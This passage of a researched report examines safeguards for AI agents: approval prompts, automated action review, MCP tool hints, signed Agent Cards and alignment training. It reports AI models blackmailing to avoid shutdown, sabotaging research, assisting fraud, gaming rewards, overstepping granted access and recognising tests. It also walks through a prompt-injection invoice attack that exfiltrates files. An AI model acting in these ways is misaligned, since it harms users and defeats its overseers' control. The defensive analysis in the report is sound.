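| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers would have added almost nothing as a second check behind the classifier. Together the two would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6 percent. The testers also blocked fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, dropping from about 17 percent early on to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

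Anthropic has an interest in this result because it sells Claude Code, which includes the classifier, although customers on most plans no longer pay extra for the computation the classifier uses. The testers were also working in an environment built for the study, so the dangerous command threatened nothing of theirs. A developer would probably do better than 13.6 percent if the command would wipe her own database. The decline over a session is harder to attribute to low stakes, because the stakes didn't change, though people may tire faster of work they don't care about.

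A catch rate also means little without a false alarm rate, since a reviewer could catch every dangerous action by blocking all actions. Anthropic's earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees. The classifier also missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. That sample is small, but its cases resemble the contract more than a clearly dangerous command does.

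Usage data suggest that customers don't read the prompts closely either. Claude Code's users approve 97 percent of permission prompts, though that proves little by itself because most of the commands are probably safe. But users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents for approval. They may reject many of them over taste rather than safety, but they must at least be reading them.

Many users have also changed their settings to get fewer prompts. Anthropic reports that as of June 2026, 49.5 percent of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands to run without confirmation. Five percent allowed any shell command, and another 43 percent allowed whole programming languages such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. The share of users with such rules was growing by about one percentage point a week. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission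 checks bypassed altogether.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 reports of agents damaging files, found that problems with user review contributed to the damage in 105. In 80 reports the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. For instance, a prompt to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains.

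Some people keep watching an agent after they stop approving its actions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which experienced Claude Code users turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. A count of approvals does not include those interruptions, which are also a form of supervision.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3 percent of those with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work.

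People did better in an independent experiment. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. Some approved or rejected each action, some relied on a model's review, and some set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of consequence, such as spending money or deleting something. Going by Yan's figures, people who reviewed each action themselves let through about 40 percent of the overreach, which is poor but far better than Anthropic's testers managed and slightly better than automated review in the same study. Yan's participants saw only 18 prompts, about everyday matters such as email and purchases, so they had less time to tire and the prompts were easier to understand.

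### How often to ask, and about what

If a standard required confirmation of every call, people would therefore click through many requests with little scrutiny. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares two guards for the same coding agent, one that refers five actions a day to a human reviewer and one that refers five hundred. The second nominally provides more oversight but can still be less safe, because the reviewer's attention runs out.

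Anthropic's figures allow a rough estimate of how good a filter has to be. Suppose a host asks only about actions that a filter flags, and that the filter flags a share r of the dangerous ones. If the prompts stay rare enough for the user to catch 17 percent of what she sees, she catches 0.17r of all dangerous actions. If the host asks about everything, she catches about 0.05 of them late in a long session. The filter does better when

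0.17r > 0.05, that is, when r > 0.29.

So a filter that finds only a third of the dangerous actions would work better than asking about everything at that stage. This estimate assumes that people stay alert when they see fewer prompts, but Yan's results cast some doubt on that. Standing rules cut the prompts from 18.0 to 10.9 per person, yet people who set rules blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than people who reviewed every action. The rule-setters had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions still came back to them, and they approved most of the overreach they were asked about.

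The content of a confirmation prompt probably matters as much as its frequency. In the invoice job, the host could ask before each of 200 deletions, or once at the start, when nobody knows which files the agent will find. It would be better to ask once, after the search and before the first deletion, and list the files on one screen. That list resembles the plans that Claude Code's users do push back on, and it gives the worker a chance to notice `supplier_2017.pdf` among file names that look like invoices.

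*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, proposes that prompts should show whether an action can be undone. If the drive keeps deleted files for 30 days, the worker hardly needs a prompt before a deletion, and the host can save her attention for the email that would send data out of the firm. The host might decide which calls need a prompt by checking whether a tool is labeled destructive, but that label is only as reliable as the server that supplied it.

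### Should an automated reviewer count?

Anthropic's classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't see the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to make a bad decision, or the results of earlier calls, which might contain planted instructions. A fast first pass flags anything suspicious, and a slower pass reasons about the flagged actions. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. This limit is useful because agents look for another route after a refusal, as *Let the Agent Do It?* notes.

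A reviewer built this way would probably stop the agent from obeying the planted instruction, since the worker never mentioned the outside address. It would probably let the agent delete the contract, because the worker asked for old invoices to be deleted, the contract is in the invoice folder, and the reviewer hasn't seen what the file contains. It wouldn't protect the payroll files either if the host let the agent read files without review, as Claude Code does. Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the classifier had recognized the danger but misjudged whether the user's words authorized the action.

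MCP recommends asking a human, so a host that runs in auto mode departs from the recommendation, which the word SHOULD allows. Such departures are becoming normal. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode was the default for interactive sessions on every plan by 12 November. If MCP changed SHOULD to MUST, these hosts would have to break the rule or go back to asking users to approve actions. Anthropic's evidence suggests that those approvals would catch fewer dangerous commands than the classifier does.

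Whether a standard should require a person to confirm an action depends on what the confirmation is for. If it is meant to catch mistakes, the standard should accept any reviewer that is separate from the acting model and does well enough on published tests, including tests of false alarms. But a confirmation can also document that an authorized person agreed to spend money or destroy a record, and a classifier cannot give that agreement on the person's behalf. AP2 reflects this by keeping language models off the screen where the user approves a mandate. Anthropic also still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. That advice is consistent with its study if such reviews are rare enough for people to take them seriously.

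A workable rule for MCP might leave routine calls to automated review and require a person's confirmation only for actions that have serious consequences and can't be undone. For those few actions, the server could ask the person on its own page or require a signed mandate, so it wouldn't have to rely on the host to report whether the person had confirmed.

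## Capability declarations: what tools and agents say about themselves

A host that prompts people only about serious actions needs a way to identify them. The office worker's host has no access to the code behind the drive's tools, so it has to rely on what the server's developer has declared about them. In MCP, developers make these capability declarations through tool annotations, which are optional hints attached to each tool. In A2A, an agent's operator makes them by publishing an Agent Card. Neither protocol checks whether the declarations are true.

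### MCP's four hints

The server sends its hints with the tool list, before the model proposes any call. The entry for the drive's deletion tool might look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "delete_file",
  "description": "Permanently deletes a file from the drive",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": { "path": { "type": "string" } }
  },
  "annotations": {
    "readOnlyHint": false,
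    "destructiveHint": true,
    "idempotentHint": true,
    "openWorldHint": false
  }
}
```

The definitions and defaults below come from Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, a reference page for one of the official software kits. The suggested uses come from a March 2026 post on the Model Context Protocol blog.

| Hint | Meaning if `true` | Default | What a host might do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
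| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | `false` | Skip the confirmation prompt if `true` |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool may delete or overwrite, not only add | `true` | Show a warning first if `true` |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the same call has no further effect | `false` | Retry after a failure if `true` |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with an open-ended set of outside entities, as a web search does | `true` | Check the results for untrusted content if `true` |

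The second and third hints matter only for tools that aren't read-only. Deleting a file is idempotent because a second attempt finds nothing to delete. Paying an invoice usually isn't, so a host that retries after losing the server's response may pay twice.

The defaults are deliberately cautious. If a developer leaves the hints out, the host should assume that the tool can change and destroy things, is unsafe to repeat, and reaches the outside world.

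### What hosts do with the hints

Hosts that use the hints do so differently. *MCP Tool Annotations* (Dumbris, 2026) reports that Claude Code runs read-only tools in parallel, ChatGPT's developer mode labels each tool "READ" or "WRITE", and VS Code asks for confirmation unless a tool is marked read-only.

Most hosts ignore the destructive hint, the warning that matters most for the invoice job. *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traced how 41 open-source hosts and agent development kits handle an ordinary tool call. In 39 of them, the hint made no difference, because they either prompted for approval regardless or ignored it. Thirty-two had no approval step by default. The clear exception was Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, which skips the prompt only for tools marked non-destructive and either read-only or closed-world.

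The researchers also tested what happens when a hint is the only safeguard. They built a small note-keeping server and marked its deletion tool as destructive. In the list of notes, they planted an instruction to delete one called "tax records 2025". They ran five inexpensive models through four development kits that have no approval step by default. One model never tried to obey the instruction. The other four made 180 attempts, and every one succeeded.

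Hosts could require approval for far more destructive tools by honoring the cautious defaults. Yao and colleagues paired a sample of 269 destructive tools with 25 host applications and found that in a weighted 60.7 percent of pairs, the tool could run without any enforced approval. If every application prompted for approval unless a tool's hints marked it as read-only or non-destructive, that share would fall to 5.4 percent. If every application supported elicitation instead, the share would fall only to 56.7 percent, because few servers use it.

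But users would also get many more prompts. For tools that the researchers' filter flagged as destructive but that weren't, the share of pairs in which the user gets a prompt would rise from 32.5 to 82.6 percent. People review prompts less carefully as they get more of them, so the gain in safety would be smaller than the fall to 5.4 percent suggests.

### Missing and mistaken hints

Hosts that honored the defaults would prompt so often because many developers leave the hints out. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, collected the tool lists of 4,838 remote servers from MCP's official registry. Of the 98,291 tools, 74 percent had at least one hint, but 45 percent came from a single publisher who set all four hints on every tool. Among the remaining tools, 52.8 percent had at least one hint.

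In *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, Afsar (2026) randomly sampled 400 servers that run on the user's own machine, of which 195 started. Of their 2,766 tools, 58.8 percent had no hints. Seventy-two servers had hints on every tool and 122 had none, which suggests that developers decide once for a whole server whether to add hints. Even MCP's own example server had hints on only one of its 18 tools until May 2026, when olaservo (2026) added the rest in *feat(everything): add tool-level annotations to get-annotated-message*.

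Much less is known about how often hints are wrong. The 5.4 percent remaining in Yao and colleagues' calculation is a rough guide, since it consists of destructive tools that developers had marked as safe. But it covers only tools that the researchers' filter flagged. When the researchers added the destructive tools the filter had missed, the remainder rose to at least 10.6 percent across all 41 hosts and kits.

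Evidence about tool descriptions points the same way. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, used a language model to compare 19,200 descriptions with the code behind them. If F stands for a tool's functions and E for its effects on its surroundings, they counted a mismatch when

F(claimed) ≠ F(actual), or E(actual) ⊄ E(claimed).

By this definition, 9.93 percent of the descriptions were wrong. One of the paper's examples is a weather tool that also saves the city to a usage history, updates the user's profile and reports the query to an analytics service. This can happen without malice, because developers often change code without updating its description. A developer might well mark the weather tool read-only, although MCP's definition of read-only excludes any tool that creates, updates or deletes data in any system.

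### What use is a hint that can't be trusted?

The maintainers saw this problem before they adopted annotations. During the review, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked what a client could do with a hint it knew it couldn't trust. Basil Hosmer, who had written the proposal, argued that clients should ignore every annotation from an untrusted server, including the display title. The MCP project describes the result as a compromise. The specification calls every annotation a hint and requires clients to treat hints as untrusted unless they come from trusted servers. Each client decides how much weight to give them.

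The defaults make Spahr-Summers' question harder to answer. Each is the most cautious value, so a cautious hint only repeats what a host that follows the specification already assumes. Any other value would justify fewer precautions, but the host can't rely on it if the server is untrusted. A warning such as `destructiveHint: true` is therefore useful mainly to a host that doesn't apply the defaults. It is fairly safe to believe, since a developer gains little by falsely calling a tool dangerous.

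Much then depends on which servers count as trusted, and the specification leaves that to the host. Most clients treat any installed server as trusted. If the worker installs a stranger's drive connector, her host will probably rely on its hints as much as on those from a server her firm runs.

In the March post, the maintainers proposed asking whether a new annotation is a hint or a contract. A hint informs a decision and should remain useful even if some servers get it wrong, while a contract enforces something. If an annotation is valuable only when it is true, they argue, it belongs in the authorization layer, the transport or the runtime. Someone who needs a guarantee that a tool can't send data out should use network controls or a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach.

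`readOnlyHint` doesn't comfortably pass this test. Its most common use is to skip a confirmation prompt, which the same post acknowledges makes sense only if the host trusts the hint. Relying on the hint is much safer when a contract backs it. If the drive's connector holds only a `files:read` token and the drive enforces that scope, the host can skip the prompt because a mislabeled tool can't use that token to delete the firm's files.

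Trofimov and Novikov argue that agents need more contracts than MCP offers. They list eight ways a series of successful calls can leave the world in the wrong state, such as a duplicate payment or a canceled trip with a non-refundable flight. The hints address only the first of these, and only partly, because `idempotentHint` gives the server no identifier for recognizing a repeated payment. A host that has lost a response also needs to find out whether the payment happened, and no hint lets it do so.

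### What a signed Agent Card proves

In A2A the declaration covers a whole agent. According to A2A Protocol's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, its Agent Card gives the agent's identity, capabilities, skills, address and authentication requirements. A company that offers to mail the worker's summary might publish this one, with the signature shortened:

```json
{
  "name": "Mail Agent",
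  "description": "Sends messages and keeps no copies",
  "version": "1.0.0",
  "supportedInterfaces": [{
    "url": "https://mail.example.com/a2a",
    "protocolBinding": "JSONRPC",
    "protocolVersion": "1.0"
  }],
  "capabilities": { "streaming": false },
  "defaultInputModes": ["text/plain"],
  "defaultOutputModes": ["text/plain"],
  "skills": [{
    "id": "send",
    "name": "Send a message",
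    "description": "Emails text to one recipient",
    "tags": ["email"]
  }],
  "signatures": [{ "protected": "eyJ...", "signature": "QFd..." }]
}
```

The `capabilities` field covers protocol features such as streaming. The card's most important safety claim, that the agent keeps no copies, is ordinary prose in the description. The worker's host can't check that claim because it can't see inside the other company's agent.

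The signature is optional. It works as follows:

1. The publisher converts the card to a canonical form, with fixed spacing and field order, so that the same content always produces the same bytes.
2. The publisher signs those bytes with a private key and attaches the signature to the card.
3. The client recreates the canonical form and checks the signature with the publisher's public key.

A valid signature shows that the key's holder issued the card and that nobody has changed it since. According to AG2, an open-source agent framework, this prevents someone from altering or replacing the card to send the worker's data to a different host, remove a login requirement or advertise skills that the real agent lacks. A signature still covers a card that has passed through a registry or cache, whereas the encryption that protects web connections doesn't.

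The client also needs to know whose key to accept. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* points out that somebody has to decide which issuers to trust, where to get their keys and what to do when a key is revoked. Clients should verify signatures when they are present, but if the host also accepts unsigned cards, an attacker can replace a signed card with an unsigned one.

None of this shows that the card is accurate. The signature on "keeps no copies" is still valid even if the mail company stores every message. But the signature would let the worker's firm prove later that the company made the statement, which would be hard with an unsigned card or an MCP hint.

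### Three conditions for data theft

Even a complete and honest set of hints can miss a danger that arises only when an agent combines tools. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, identifies three conditions that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. For each tool i in a session, let pᵢ, uᵢ and eᵢ be true if the tool meets the first, second or third condition. The session is exposed if

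(p₁ ∨ … ∨ pₙ) ∧ (u₁ ∨ … ∨ uₙ) ∧ (e₁ ∨ … ∨ eₙ).

No single tool has to meet all three conditions. The invoice job meets them from the start, because the agent has tools for both the drive and email. Suppose that both servers' developers have annotated their tools honestly:

| What the agent does | Hints on the tool | Condition it meets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Searches the drive for invoices | Read-only, closed-world | Private data |
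| Opens an invoice that contains a planted instruction | Read-only, closed-world | Untrusted content |
| Opens the other files in the folder, as instructed | Read-only, closed-world | Private data |
| Emails copies to an outside address | Not read-only, non-destructive, open-world | A way to send data out |

A host that relies on these hints runs the first three steps without prompting the worker. If it prompts her only for destructive tools, it also sends the email without a prompt. If it prompts her for every tool that isn't read-only, she sees a prompt before the email is sent, but she expects this job to send one and may not look closely at the address.

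The developer of the drive's server had good reason to call it closed-world, since it deals only with the firm's own files, but couldn't know that outsiders wrote the invoices. `openWorldHint` also combines two risks, as Dumbris notes, because it covers both tools that bring in outside text and tools that send data out.

Model Context Protocol cites a similar attack, which researchers demonstrated by combining a malicious Google Calendar event, an MCP calendar server and a tool that runs code on the user's machine. The code tool was the most dangerous part because it could send out anything the agent could read. MCP contributed by making these parts easy to combine.

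A host could interrupt the invoice attack by keeping a history of the session, as the Bounded Agents design does. Once the agent has read an outsider's text, the host would put tighter limits on any tool that can send data out. Banning email entirely would block the job, so the host could allow email only to the recipient the worker named.

### Proposals for richer annotations

To apply such a rule, a host needs to know which tools meet which conditions, and the four hints don't provide that. Dumbris describes a community discussion of three more hints. `sensitiveHint` would mark tools that return private data, `egressHint` would mark tools that can send data out, and `reversibleHint` would distinguish moving a file to the trash from deleting it permanently.

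A more ambitious proposal, SEP-1913, would also label the results that tools return. (SEP stands for Specification Enhancement Proposal, the form in which people suggest changes to MCP.) The labels would carry over from one call to the next. If rₖ is the sensitivity of the kth result and sₖ the sensitivity of the session after it, then

sₖ = max(sₖ₋₁, rₖ).

So if the agent opened the payroll spreadsheet, the session would remain highly sensitive, and the host could apply stricter rules to the email at the end. Caution would accumulate over the session much as scopes do under step-up authorization. But a long session may reach the highest sensitivity level early and stay there, and if the host then asks about every email, it is again prompting too often.

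kapil8811's *added initial scaffolding files with python ref SDK*, a proposed implementation of SEP-1913, gives an idea of how much servers would have to declare. Its labels cover several kinds of sensitive data, including health and financial records, as well as where data comes from and goes to and how severe an action's outcome could be.

Some maintainers doubt that more labels will help. Jonathan Hefner objected to an early draft of another proposal because he couldn't see how it would change a client's behavior. The maintainers suggest that companies first try new labels in `_meta`, MCP's existing field for custom data, and return with evidence from real use. But general-purpose hosts won't recognize these private labels, so this works best where one organization runs both the host and the server.

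Yao and colleagues propose a declaration in the other direction, with the host telling the server that it obtains human approval. Without it, if every destructive tool required elicitation, 71 percent of the pairs with applications would end in a refusal, sometimes after the user had already approved the call in the host's own prompt. A host could still make a false declaration, but the change would help honest hosts and servers coordinate.

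None of these ideas has reached the specification. Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter*, written in April 2026, lists four active proposals, including SEP-1913, all of them drafts. The group it was written for has participants from several large AI and software companies, but it can only make recommendations. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists no change to the annotations in the July revision, so the current version still has the four hints that MCP adopted in March 2025.

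### Hints as evidence for a policy

The best case for hints treats them as one input to a policy engine, a program that applies fixed rules to each proposed call. The hints don't have to be fully reliable if the engine compares them with other evidence. For the invoice job, the rules might look like this:

| Evidence | Decision |
| --- | --- |
| The firm runs the server, the tool is marked read-only, and the token permits only reading | Run the call |
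| A stranger runs the server, and the tool is marked read-only | Ignore the hint and ask |
| Any server marks the tool as destructive | Ask, and list the files |
| A tool marked read-only has changed a file | Block it and report it |
| The agent has read an invoice and now proposes an email | Allow it only to the recipient the worker named |

A hint from an unknown server can make these rules stricter but never looser. Dumbris, who develops a proxy that sits between agents and servers, suggests that a proxy could supply some of the other evidence. It could infer a tool's behavior from the tool's network requests and file changes, and raise an alarm if a server's hints changed between sessions.

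Without hints, a host would have to ask about everything or guess from a tool's name and description, and guessing works badly. When Yao and colleagues checked their own filter, which looked for verbs such as "delete" and other signs of danger, it flagged only 54 of the 188 destructive tools found in 40 repositories. A tool's developer usually knows whether it deletes anything, and a hint is an easy way to pass that on.

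These rules would stop the planted instruction from sending files to an outside address. They wouldn't protect the contract unless the worker noticed `supplier_2017.pdf` in the list, because `delete_file` has the same hints for every file. The annotations group is considering runtime annotations, which could differ between calls. The drive could then mark a deletion as riskier if someone had opened the file last week, information that neither the model nor the host is likely to have.

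## Constraints trained into the model

Scopes, prompts and hints don't handle the contract well because the programs that apply them don't read it. The office worker's agent can, and if it finds that `supplier_2017.pdf` is a supply agreement that runs until 2028, it has good reason to leave the file alone and ask her. The developer's training largely determines whether the agent opens the file and what it does next.

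### Examples and feedback

A language model first learns to continue text from the internet, books and code, which doesn't particularly teach it to be careful with other people's files. Developers train such habits in afterwards, mostly through examples and feedback.

An example might be a transcript in which an agent finds a contract in an invoice folder and asks before deleting it. Training adjusts the model's weights to make that response more probable. If x is the text the agent has read and y₁, …, yₙ are the tokens of the response (a token is a word or a piece of one), training minimizes

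L = −[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)].

Feedback works on responses that the model writes itself. In a method that Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI described in 2022, people compare responses to the same request, and a separate reward model learns to give higher scores to the ones they prefer. The gap between two scores corresponds to a probability:

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))).

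When a reward model scores one response two points above another, the estimated chance that a person would prefer the higher-scoring response is 88 percent. The language model then writes many responses, and reinforcement learning makes the high-scoring kinds more likely. For agents, the score often comes from a program that checks whether the agent finished the task.

Both methods change the probabilities of what the model writes through adjustments spread over billions of weights, so they leave no stored rule that somebody could look up. Because a model gives some probability to every token it could write next, training can make a forbidden tool call very rare but not impossible.

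Training also reinforces whatever earns a high score, even if the developer meant to reward something else. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a training run in which the model began writing notes to "the reviewer", even on tasks that hadn't mentioned one. It also added many disclaimers to raise a score meant to reward honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training and changed the tasks. During a month-long freeze that began in April, Anthropic flagged more than 10 percent of its training environments, the simulated settings in which a model practices, for faults such as rewards a model could earn by cheating.

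### Whose instructions count

An agent also needs to learn whose instructions to follow. In 2024, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed training models on an instruction hierarchy, a ranking of the sources of the text a model receives. The application developer's instructions come first, then the user's, and text from tools and websites comes last. The model learns to follow a lower-ranked instruction if it is consistent with the higher-ranked ones, and otherwise to respond as if it had never read it.

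In the invoice job, the worker's request takes priority over the instruction in the small print to provide copies of the folder. But she might also have told the agent to follow the firm's retention policy, which is a file on the drive. The model would read that file through a tool too, so it can't ignore every instruction that comes from a tool and has to judge whether each one serves her request. The model also depends on the host to label text correctly. If the host pastes the invoice into the worker's message, the model receives the small print as if she had written it.

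Developers can strengthen this ranking by training the model on simulated emails, web pages and tool results that contain malicious instructions, and rewarding it for finishing the user's task without obeying them. The training data also needs harmless instructions, or the model may learn to ignore the retention policy. The attacks need to vary too, because a model that has only seen "ignore previous instructions" may still obey a fake notice from the firm's accounts department.

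### Written principles

No set of examples covers every situation an agent will meet, so some developers also train models on general principles. In an early version that Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model criticizes its own responses against a list of principles and rewrites them, and the rewritten responses become training data. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* is a much longer statement of principles, which one company writes for everyone who uses its models. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not always live up to it.

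One way to train on such a document is to turn it into conversations. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, did this with conversations in which a user asks for advice on an ethical dilemma:

1. They divided the constitution into short sections.
2. For each section, a Claude model invented a user with a difficult problem and then improved the wording of the request.
3. Claude drafted a response, with an extra instruction that encouraged it to follow the constitution.
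4. Claude reread the conversation alongside the relevant section and rewrote the response to fit it better.
5. The researchers trained a model on the finished conversations.

They also trained models on synthetic documents, such as articles about the constitution and stories about AI systems that behave well. These documents resemble the text a model first learns from, and models learned the constitution's content better from them than from the same material written as questions and answers.

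Such documents can change what a model learns from later examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on documents about different sets of principles, then trained both on identical examples of good behavior. The models adopted different values. An example of an agent asking before it deletes a contract could teach a model to protect contracts, to ask before doing anything permanent, or to ask before doing anything at all.

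### The case for training

A trained disposition applies whichever tool the model uses. If the worker's agent can't delete a file through MCP, it might try a shell command or the drive's website, and a rule in MCP covers neither. A disposition to leave contracts alone applies to all three routes, and also on servers that require no authentication.

The model can also judge meaning. A well-trained agent that opens the salary spreadsheet can recognize that the worker didn't ask about salaries, stop reading, and leave the salaries out of the summary, even if its token lets it read the whole drive.

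Training can also cover cases that nobody foresaw. A model that has learned to check before taking an irreversible action may avoid deleting a misfiled contract, even when the agent's token permits it.

The strongest evidence that training works concerns planted instructions, known as prompt injections. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside company, to test several models in July 2026. The company ran each of 72 scenarios, which it had kept from Anthropic, 10 times per model. Each scenario contained an injection, which succeeded if the agent took an action that would have caused irreversible harm outside the test, such as leaking sensitive data or committing fraud.

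The Claude models ran in Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ran in Codex, each with and without the product's automated review of actions:

| Model | Attacks that succeeded without review | Attacks that succeeded with review |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Latest Claude models | 0.09% on average | 0 of 720 for each of Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% | 5.83% |

In this test, the choice of model mattered more than the review. Codex's review cut successful attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol from 137 to 42 of 720, but the Claude models did far better without any review. If the 0.09 percent average covers the same three Claude models, two of 2,160 attempts succeeded.

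These figures call for caution. Anthropic paid for the comparison with its competitor OpenAI, which released a new version of its automated review shortly before Anthropic published the results. Trajectory Labs gave both products the same plain browser tools and left out the protections in each company's browser extension. It also tuned the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. Real attackers can tune theirs against the model they are targeting, and would probably succeed more often.

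Zero successes in 720 attempts also doesn't mean that the true rate is zero. If it were p, the chance of seeing no success in n independent attempts would be (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent gives

p ≈ 3/n,

which is about 0.4 percent for 720 attempts. But ten attempts at one scenario aren't independent, since an attack that fails once will probably fail again. Counting the 72 scenarios instead, the result is compatible with a rate as high as about 4 percent.

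Low success rates still matter because an attacker can target many firms. Suppose he sends the planted invoice to 1,000 firms whose agents run without review, and it works as often as the attacks in the test. He could expect about one success if the firms all used the Claude models, and about 190 if they used GPT-5.6 Sol. Both companies have since released newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, so today's rates may differ.

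The test doesn't cover the contract or the payroll files, because neither involves an attacker. Anthropic describes two similar errors by agents its staff were using. An agent that failed to upload a report to an internal drive tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Another, asked to set up read-only access to billing, tried to use a role with full administrative control. Claude Code's automated review stopped both, but the models' training hadn't prevented either attempt.

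### How far training carries over

Developers can't train on every situation, so a model-level constraint is only useful if it carries over to situations missing from the training. Kutasov and colleagues studied a case where it hadn't. Nearly all of Anthropic's training against harmful behavior for the Claude 4 models consisted of conversations without tools. This had been enough for chatbots, but in fictional tests where the models acted as agents, they sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down.

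The researchers compared several ways of fixing this in Claude Sonnet 4. They measured how often the model blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime:

| Added training | Approximate size | Misconduct in the tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios in which the agent behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar scenarios in which the agent also explains its ethical reasons | 30 million tokens | 3% |
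| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Conversations that advise a user on an ethical dilemma | 3 million tokens | 1% |

The advice conversations look little like the tests, because they contain no tools and the user faces the dilemma. Yet they worked as well as 28 times as much training on close imitations of the tests. Without the rewriting in step 4, the rate rose to 19 percent. The reasons seem to have taught the model something that the good behavior alone did not.

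The close imitations also failed to lower the rate of misbehavior in separate audits, although they lowered it in the tests they resembled. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios of this kind. The model almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5. A developer who trains a model on a test therefore learns little from a low score about how the model behaves elsewhere.

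The name a host gives its agent can affect how the agent behaves. In a test that gave Claude Sonnet 4 a chance to sabotage cancer research, the model behaved considerably worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that the model then fell back on what it had learned from fiction about AI systems. This result comes from an older model, but many companies give their agents names of their own, and they should test an agent under the name it will use.

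The evidence on training models with documents about good behavior is mixed. Kutasov and colleagues used stories and articles about the constitution to reduce the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent, and the benefit survived further reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a much less encouraging result. OpenAI trained one copy of a model similar to o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AI systems that behave well, a second on documents about AI systems that behave badly, and a third on neither. All three then learned mathematics, coding and reasoning. The first copy did best on multiple-choice questions closely related to the documents, but the three copies' average scores on tests of agents didn't differ significantly.

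The two experiments used different documents and models, which may explain part of the difference in results. Kutasov and colleagues also followed their documents with reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness, which pushes in the same direction as the documents, while OpenAI deliberately left safety training out. Developers train agents heavily on coding and similar tasks, so it matters whether a constraint survives that training. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents searched for training methods against ten known faults, such as deception, and the best methods also worked on new tests and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But this work also leaves the question open because, as Anthropic notes, nobody tested whether the gains last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

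Rewarding good traits directly may carry over better, at least in some models. *Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) repeated an OpenAI experiment that rewarded traits such as truthfulness in realistic scenarios. It reproduced the broad improvements on one open model but got much weaker results on others, perhaps because its training data was not good enough or newer models had less room to improve.

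Removing bad examples from training data doesn't reliably remove the behavior. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, traced a tendency to blackmail in a version of Google's Gemini partly to the model that had written its training responses. For some small sets of prompts, having a different model write the responses removed the tendency, but deleting the prompts and their responses did not. So even a service that could inspect an agent's training data couldn't reliably infer the agent's tendencies from it.

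People inside Anthropic don't consider the problem solved. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training often fails to carry over to new situations, and that attempts to shape Claude's character tend to affect only a narrow range of settings. This is compatible with the success of the advice conversations, which Kutasov and colleagues measured on particular tests and mostly on smaller or older models, cautioning that a rate of zero on those tests is no guarantee. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) has since described other failures, in which agents built on leading models sabotaged code and assisted fraud.

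The tests are also getting harder to interpret because models often recognize them. cheema (2026) discusses Anthropic's audits of Claude Mythos 5.2 in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. In 43 percent of the transcripts, readings of the model's internal activity suggested that it treated the situation as a test and that this affected a substantive choice. The figure was 32 percent for Claude Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about how this changed the model's behavior. If models behave better when they recognize a test, their scores overstate how well they behave in a real office.

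### Reasoning toward the task

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfigured test environment left the connection open. The models also ran without the usual safeguards against cyberattacks, as is normal in such tests.

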